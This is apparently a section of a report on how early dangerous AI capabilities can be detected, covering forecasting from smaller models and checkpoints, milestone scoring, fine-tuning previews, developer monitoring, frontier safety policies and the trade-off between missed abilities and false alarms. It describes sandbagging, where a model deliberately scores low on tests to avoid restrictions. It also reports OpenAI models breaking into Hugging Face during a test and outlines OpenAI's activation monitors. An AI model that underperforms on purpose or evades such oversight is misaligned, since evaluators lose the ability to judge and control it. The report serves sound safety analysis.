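### Which cases come to light?

These cases can't show how often averages miss important abilities, because any list of examples is biased in two directions and nobody knows which bias is larger. A list omits abilities that nobody has noticed, which makes hidden abilities look too rare. It also contains too many striking cases, which makes hidden abilities look too common. People remember a model that breaks a signature scheme, but hardly anyone writes about the many abilities that improved about as much as the index did.

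Researchers are also more likely to discover abilities whose results are easy to check. Anthropic could test its HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack on weakened AES. An equally important ability in a field where checking takes years might go unnoticed for much longer.

Early reports also tend to be exaggerated. In their first weeks using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. Anthropic says it investigated only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed at the time.

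A test that covers a whole class of problems reduces this bias, because it counts failures as well as successes. Fluri and colleagues included nearly all the losing entries from four standards competitions, whether or not a model had broken them. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each of the five models broke 6 to 12 (4% to 8%) at full strength. The models had much smaller budgets than the $100,000 Anthropic spent on HAWK, so a more expensive search might well break more.

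## Which warning signs are available, and how early?

In most of these cases, people discovered the ability only after the model was finished. A developer who expects an ability before training can change the training or prepare safeguards, rather than only limit further harm after an incident. But early signs are usually less certain than late ones, and almost all of them require someone to name the ability first.

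### Before training

The earliest forecasts come from smaller models. A developer gives them a task, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the planned model. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on programming problems this way, using models trained with a thousandth of the computation. If a developer's largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to about five years of growth.

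This works only if the smaller models can already do the task to some extent. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that when every existing model scores at chance, there was no known way to predict whether or when a larger one would improve. The forecast also assumes the training method stays the same, and it covers only the task the developer chose, so even a perfect forecast for programming problems would not have indicated a model's skill at breaking signature schemes.

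### During training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one for the skills that a dangerous ability builds on. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, developers mostly watch the average loss and occasionally run a benchmark. If the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stops rising, they can't tell whether the model lacks fluency with numbers, the ability to plan several steps or an understanding of the wording. Separate tests of these skills would show which is missing.

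Evaluators can test which skills are prerequisites for others. The same paper describes 2023 work by Chen and colleagues, who count skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. Evaluators could run such experiments on small models, at least for skills that small models can learn.

Developers probably get only weeks of warning. If pretraining lasts three months and the prerequisites appear halfway through, the developer has about six weeks before pretraining ends, plus the length of post-training. But the ability may appear much sooner, because models often learn a combined skill soon after its parts and occasionally before them.

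A checkpoint may also contain signs of a skill that no test score shows yet. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a single sparse parity problem. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly. During the flat period, a simple measure of how far the network's parameters had moved from their starting values rose steadily. The gradient pulled slightly but consistently toward the relevant input positions, so the network was not succeeding through a lucky random search, even though the accuracy curve looked that way.

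Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorized the training examples and only much later got new sums right. The researchers found that the finished network used a general method that represents numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies. They then removed those frequencies from earlier checkpoints and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. The damage grew steadily from about 1,400 passes through the data, which showed that the network had been building the general method long before it could solve new sums reliably, after about 9,400 passes.

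Neither measure would be a practical warning sign by itself. The distance that parameters have moved shows that a network is learning something, but not what. The measure that Nanda and colleagues used is specific to one skill, but they could define it only because they had already reverse-engineered a network with that skill. It might give warning in a second network that learned the same method. It couldn't be computed for a critical capability that no model has yet, because nobody would know which part to remove.

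A simpler sign is the probability that a model assigns to a correct answer before it produces one. Suppose this probability is one in a million at one checkpoint, one in 100,000 after twice as much training and one in 10,000 after another doubling. A model that answers each question once will score zero at all three checkpoints, but if the trend continues, it will be right one time in ten after three more doublings.

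Evaluators can calculate the probability a model assigns to the correct answer only if they know that answer, so this measure suits arithmetic better than open-ended tasks such as planning an attack. The probability also doesn't always rise gradually. Snell and colleagues used it to score models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still found that improvement began at a threshold.

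### Before release

Once a model is finished, evaluators can test it on whole tasks. Milestone scoring gives credit for each stage the model completes, so it can show progress before the first complete success. On AISI's simulated company network, for example, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. Opus 4.6 was in use by early February 2026, so a milestone score could have given evaluators about two months' notice of the first complete success.

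The milestone score would not have accurately forecast how often the models finished. If the 32 steps came in order and were all equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply 95.3% reliability per step and a 21% chance of finishing. Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply a 46% chance. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished three times, which is lower than both estimates, although the sample is small. This is probably because attempts tend to stall at the same hard steps. A model can complete many early steps and then stay stuck at a hard one for a long time, in which case a high milestone score would be a false alarm.

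Rare successes can also be an early warning, and running more attempts reveals them sooner. With ten attempts, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success only if the model succeeds at least 26% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, a rate of 0.3% is enough. If the success rate grew tenfold every four months, the larger test would detect the ability almost eight months earlier. Opus 4.6 showed this kind of warning sign when it produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. Running more attempts provides no warning if the success rate jumps from zero to a high value, and it becomes expensive when each attempt takes hours.

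Evaluators can also have an expert help the model at the point where it fails and see whether it can do the rest. If a model fails at the seventh of 20 steps, an ordinary test doesn't show whether it could do the other 13. If it completes all of them after one hint, it lacks only one skill the task requires, and the next model may well have that skill. An attacker who can supply that step can already use the current model to complete the task. However, when Højmark and colleagues used results from expert help to make numerical forecasts, the forecasts were poor.

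### Fine-tuning as a preview of the next model

Further training on examples of a task, called fine-tuning, often lets a model do something it can't do when it has only a prompt with a few examples. Snell and colleagues used this to predict when later models would manage with the prompt alone. They describe a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* sets how fast the score rises. *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning raises *E*, so weaker models can begin to do the task, and more fine-tuning examples raise it further. The relation with the number of examples, *D*, is roughly

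E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune existing models on different numbers of examples, fit the constants *k*, *α* and *C*, and extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

In an example with invented numbers, improvement begins at a loss of 2.3 with 8,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 125. Each eightfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1. With five examples in a prompt, the threshold should be about 1.95. If the best current model has a loss of 2.05, it will score at chance when prompted. But the developer can forecast that a successor with a loss below 1.95 will score above chance.

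Snell and colleagues tested the method on the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or close to chance on all four tests, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They then left out the small model's later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table shows how many times as much computation it took to train the first model with the ability as the best model used in the forecast. The last column converts this ratio into time, assuming that training computation grows fourfold a year.

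| Test | How far ahead, in computation | Equivalent notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

This is one of the few methods shown to work before an ability is visible in ordinary tests, but the figures are somewhat optimistic. They are based on the earliest successful forecast, and on GSM8K a later forecast that used more data failed. The standard for success was also loose, since a forecast only had to be within 0.1 of the true threshold. In another experiment, the researchers estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 would need almost five times as many parameters to lower its loss by 0.15, so an error of 0.1 could misplace an ability by a factor of two or three in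 model size. Many of the errors were much smaller, however.

The LLaMA 2 experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned models to predict that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the prediction because there was no larger LLaMA 2.

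Critical capabilities are hard to forecast this way mainly because good examples are scarce. The most useful forecasts came from fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, and few people could write that many good ones for an entirely new kind of attack. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold at all. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out something the model has already learned. In the second case, anyone able to fine-tune the model could have the ability now.

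### After release

Once the public starts using a model, the developer can look for unexpected abilities through usage monitoring and incident reports. Unlike tests, these can reveal an ability that nobody thought of in advance. They come too late to prevent its first use, but they can warn the developer about later uses or about the next model. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer can't monitor their use at all.

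The same signs can come from inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on them because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The monitoring might have revealed that mistake.

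*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. It is now mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

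### What a low score leaves open

A verified success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the evaluators didn't bring it out. They may have used a poor prompt, given the model the wrong tools or stopped too soon, as in the first runs of Claude's work on AES. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year of its safety policy, some of its tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

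Even careful evaluators have less time than the public to find out what a model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a warning that no small team can bring out everything that internet users eventually will, so developers should set their thresholds lower. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it. The exception is AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff.

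A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might detect that it is being tested and predict that a high score would lead to restrictions. Better prompts might not solve this, because the model could still underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning on correct answers may help because it rewards the model for using abilities it already has. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use may also help. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company still needs better tests for sandbagging.

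### What the companies' policies require

The leading developers have written policies that name certain abilities, call for separate tests for them, and require safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Nine companies' policies address how often to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table summarizes three of these policies.

| Company | Abilities with their own thresholds | Timing | Margin below the threshold |
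|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth and situational awareness | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after a substantial change | An alert threshold and a "safety buffer", without a fixed number |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level | The High level comes before the Critical one |
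| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research | Every six months under the October 2024 policy; regular risk reports on its models since February 2026 | Sixfold in scale under the 2023 policy, which the company's tests could not reliably establish |

Google's alert thresholds are meant to go off if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. The weak point is how it decides whether to retest a new version of an existing model. It first checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially, using information such as its size and general benchmark scores, and may add short versions of the tests for specific dangerous skills. When it doesn't add them, Google relies on averages to decide whether to look for a rare ability, so a new version could become much better at one dangerous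 skill without triggering a full assessment.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective training computation, on versions of the model fine-tuned for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary from that time. If computation grows fourfold a year, that means a test every six months. The current framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it gives no details of the tests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, which would move the safety decision from release to training.

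Anthropic has been unusually open about how hard it is to measure a margin. Its 2023 policy called for a buffer large enough that a model could be scaled up roughly sixfold before it reached the threshold. In 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that no existing technique could predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions and the observation that abilities were improving fairly smoothly. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because it had finished one round three days late and did not want to rush the work of bringing out a model's abilities.

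In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

### How much notice does a margin give?

Suppose that the dangerous level is the ability to complete attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and that a developer raises an alert at 10 hours. This is a fourfold margin. If the ability doubles every four months, the model needs two doublings to get from 10 hours to 40, so the developer has eight months. In general, for a doubling time *T* and a margin *m*,

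notice = T × log₂(m)

The developer gets all of this warning time only by testing continuously. If tests are six months apart, the ability could pass the alert level the day after one test, and the developer wouldn't find out until the next. The last column of the table subtracts those six months.

| Doubling time | Margin | Notice with continuous testing | Least notice with a test every six months |
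|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Fourfold | 16 months | 10 months |
| 4.7 months | Fourfold | 9.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 months | Fourfold | 8 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | Twofold | 4 months | None |
| 2 months | Fourfold | 4 months | None |

The top two rows use AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates of the doubling time for cyberattack skills. The later estimate cuts the worst-case notice from ten months to just over three. A developer who keeps the same margin will therefore get less notice as progress speeds up.

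Weak elicitation also reduces the margin. If outsiders can get a model to complete tasks twice as long as the evaluators can, one of the two doublings in the margin has already happened. With a doubling time of four months and a test every six, the minimum warning falls from two months to none, and the model could cross the threshold two months before the next test.

The formula is based on steady growth, but abilities improve in steps as new models are released. Mythos Preview made more than eight months' progress on the general index in two months. If an ability that doubles every four months made the same jump, it would grow at least fourfold in one release and use up the whole margin. If a skill went from no successes to many, as full-control exploits did on ExploitBench, nobody could have measured its distance to the threshold beforehand.

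A margin measured in computation has the same problem. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. It argues that another ability could plausibly change the risk over a threefold increase or less. Such a change would fit within a sixfold buffer, and a test at the lower end would miss it.

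Biology tests raise the same doubt. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt seems justified, because evaluators can track the length of the cyberattack tasks a model completes but have no comparable scale for inventing a weapon. A result below the threshold therefore doesn't show how many releases away the model is from reaching it.

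OpenAI's Astra shows how short the notice can be. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High level for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model at this level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first public warning, which OpenAI gave only after it had built the model.

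### Missed abilities and false alarms

Developers can get more notice by raising the alarm at weaker signs, but they will then raise it more often for nothing. How far they should go depends on the costs. If a missed ability costs *M* and an unnecessary precaution costs *F*, taking the precaution is worthwhile when the probability that the model has the ability is above

F / (F + M)

If missing an ability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the model has it reaches about 2%, long before test results suggest it is likely. OpenAI used a similar standard for Astra in August, which was that it could not rule out the Critical level.

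A more sensitive test isn't always better, because it may also give more false alarms. Suppose that five of every 100 models have a critical ability. One test detects the ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for 20% of the models without it. A more sensitive test detects it 99% of the time but gives a false alarm for half of the models without it. Which test is better depends on how much worse it is to miss the ability than to raise a false alarm.

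| Policy | Missed abilities | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test and no precautions | 5 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| First test | 0.5 | 19 | 44 | 119 |
| More sensitive test | 0.05 | 47.5 | 50 | 57.5 |
| Precautions for every model | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Four out of five alarms from the first test are false, but it still prevents most of the harm. The more sensitive test is better only when misses are very harmful. If they were even more harmful, a developer should stop relying on tests and take precautions with every model. OpenAI moved in that direction in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

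False alarms do harm because they trigger precautions that can delay training and block legitimate work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected Astra's safeguards to block some legitimate work by mistake. If that work is finding and repairing flaws, the delay helps attackers. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning.

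Developers can reduce this harm by restricting an ability instead of delaying the whole model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. If a restriction does a tenth as much harm as a delay, and a miss still does 50 times as much harm as a delay, the probability at which precautions become worthwhile falls from 2% to 0.2%.
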